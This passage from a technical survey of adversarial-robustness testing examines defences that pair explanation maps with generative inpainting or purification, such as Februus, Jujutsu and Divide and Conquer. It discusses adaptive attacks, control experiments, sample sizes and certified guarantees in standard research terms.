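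Gradient-based explanations create another obstacle for the attacker, who needs the gradient of a gradient. This second gradient is zero in ReLU networks because their output is piecewise linear. Zhang and colleagues replaced the slope of each ReLU with a smooth approximation, and Chen and colleagues made a similar substitution in their attack on Jujutsu. For an explanation method that itself runs a search, Zhang and colleagues alternated between updating the image and updating the explanation map.

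A complicated attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence, so Tramèr and colleagues recommend the simplest loss that captures the attacker's goal. Their attack on a defence with one detector per class is relevant to detectors with one autoencoder per class, such as Ko and Lim's. The original test attacked the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image. Targeting that detector alone reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

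Testing a randomised defence requires averaging gradients over several runs, as Lee and Kim recommend for diffusion purifiers, and repeating the final measurement. Another of the thirteen defences mixes each input with random images. Its reported robust accuracy was about 57% under the original adaptive attack, but it fell to 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues passed gradients through the mixing step, close to the 42.5% of the classifier alone. The original adaptive attack had done hardly better than an attack that ignored the defence, which was a warning sign.

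The test should also combine several attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools 40 images out of 100 and another fools 30, with 10 in common. Accuracy under the stronger attack alone is 60%, but an attacker who can use either method fools 60 images, so robust accuracy is 40%. Reused attack images also need checking. In one evaluation that Croce and colleagues re-examined, the testers had run AutoAttack on the unprotected classifier and passed the results to the defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images they passed on were clean. With properly prepared attacks, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

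The same test should also measure false positives, because combining checks increases them. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of clean inputs together flag 9.75%. If a defence repairs inputs without flagging them, the test should measure its loss of standard accuracy instead.

Time and memory affect both the defence and how well it can be tested. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined made classification 2 to 518 times slower. A slow defence is also slow to attack, which can make it look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues estimate that the adaptive patch they trained in 18 days would have taken about 540 days with Jujutsu's full explanation method.

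### Control experiments

A joint attack measures the whole defence but doesn't reveal which part is responsible for the result. Four controls can separate them:

- **The generative model without the explanation.** If uniform purification does as well, the explanation adds nothing. Pei and colleagues' comparison with DiffPure comes close to this control.
- **A random mask of equal size.** This tests whether the position of the mask matters, or only the amount of the image that the defence changes.
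- **A mask from an unrelated model.** If a mask from a different network works equally well, the defence only needs to find the main object. The designer could then stop using the attacked classifier for the mask, which would make the mask harder for an attacker to move.
- **The explanation with a simple blur or blank.** This measures what generation adds, as in Jujutsu's comparison of GAN filling with blanking.

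Each version needs its own adaptive attack. If the tester reuses attacks designed for the full defence, the simpler version may look robust only because nobody attacked it properly. Fixing the random seed is a useful fifth control, which Croce and colleagues used to separate the effect of chance from that of the optimisation.

Controls can also reveal an unexpected source of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without the masking and reconstruction and couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, compared with 15% for the whole defence. The classifier had been trained on masked and reconstructed images, and this training seems to account for much of the defence's small remaining robustness.

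Detecting a small difference between two versions of a defence takes a large sample. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of images. With 512 images, the usual sample in purification papers, the measured difference between them is uncertain by about 2.7 percentage points either way. Reducing that to one point takes about 3,800 images. Many of the differences that researchers attribute to masks are too small to detect with the usual sample.

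### How the main systems compare

The table compares tests in which the attacker took the defence into account. "Work per input" gives the measured time where available, and otherwise the main computations.

| Defence | Attack designed for the defence | Parts the attack optimised against | Effect on clean inputs | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIIDefence | BPDA | Whole defence, with approximate gradients | 99.2% correct | Several activation maps, inpainting and denoising |
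| Februus | Trigger trained to leave no trace in Grad-CAM | Explanation | Accuracy down 0.1 to 1.7 points | One Grad-CAM map and one GAN fill |
| Jujutsu | One patch hidden from the map, another made to survive repainting | Each part separately | Up to 1.7% false positives | 346 ms to detect, against 5.6 ms for the classifier alone |
| Divide and Conquer | PGD and AutoAttack, averaged over 20 draws | Purifier; gradients through the mask not reported | 93.2% correct on CIFAR-10 | 7 s and 3.4 GB for one CIFAR-10 image |
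| ExAD, autoencoder version | None reported | – | Up to 0.85% false positives | Five explanations |
| SHAP fingerprints (Sharma and colleagues) | None reported | – | 0.45% false positives | Time not reported |
| Alert-ME | Word swaps that keep the attribution maps similar | Detector, not the rewriting | 8% to 17.5% of clean texts flagged | 6.94 s |
| ExplainableGuard | None reported | – | Not reported | One call to a reasoning model |

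No documented test of these systems used a single search that followed good gradients through both the explanation and the generative model. Jujutsu comes closest. The better of the two adaptive attacks tested against it succeeded 22% of the time when the defence repainted the whole box. An attacker free to combine the two would do at least as well, but nobody has measured how much better.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a faster explanation method could reduce Jujutsu's detection time from 346 to about 6 milliseconds. The faster method would also greatly reduce the computation needed for a thorough joint attack.

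### Attackers who know less

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the classifier's parameters, the explanation code and the generative model. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a product may never see the system's output, and someone disguising network traffic may get only a few attempts. A white-box test, which assumes the attacker has all three components, overstates the danger from such attackers.

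A weaker test, using attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence, can support a more limited claim. A defence that passes protects against people who reuse existing tools, at least until those tools change. If it fails, a stronger test is unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues treat such results as a sanity check suited to an appendix, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

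An attacker's limited knowledge of a system protects it only if the attacker can't make up for the missing part. Wang and colleagues attacked Divide and Conquer without using its parameters or outputs, and their success depended on the substitute they used to prepare the attacks. Attacks prepared on a simple averaging filter succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for those prepared on a small diffusion purifier. The attacker also had the exact classifier in these experiments, so the results are less informative about systems whose classifier is secret.

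Some secrets are easier to keep, such as Jujutsu's private collection of photographs, which a defender can replace at any time, much like a password. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that switching randomly between defences is less reliable, since one attack may work on all of them. *ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about variety. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their answers, because a large and diverse set can cover the weaknesses of individual classifiers. This depends on the classifiers failing on different inputs, so a test has to measure whether they do under attack.

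### Certified guarantees

A certified defence has a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change its answer, so a better attack can't lower the guaranteed accuracy. None of the systems in the table has such a proof.

PatchGuard is one certified defence against patches. It limits how much of the image each internal feature can depend on, then masks the region with the most evidence for a class. This resembles the first half of a hybrid defence, but PatchGuard doesn't regenerate the masked region. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, it had 11.7% robust accuracy and 44.7% false positives, compared with 77.5% and 1.7% for Jujutsu. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because PatchGuard's is a minimum for every patch its proof covers, while Jujutsu's is a maximum that a better attack may reduce.

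A hybrid could in principle use randomised smoothing against small perturbations. This method adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.32.

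The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it could also apply to an explanation method, a generative model and a classifier treated as a single classifier. The noise would have to be added before any of them ran, but Divide and Conquer computes its mask before adding noise. The defence would also have to explain and repair every noisy copy. At Jujutsu's current speed, explaining 1,000 copies of one image would take almost six minutes.
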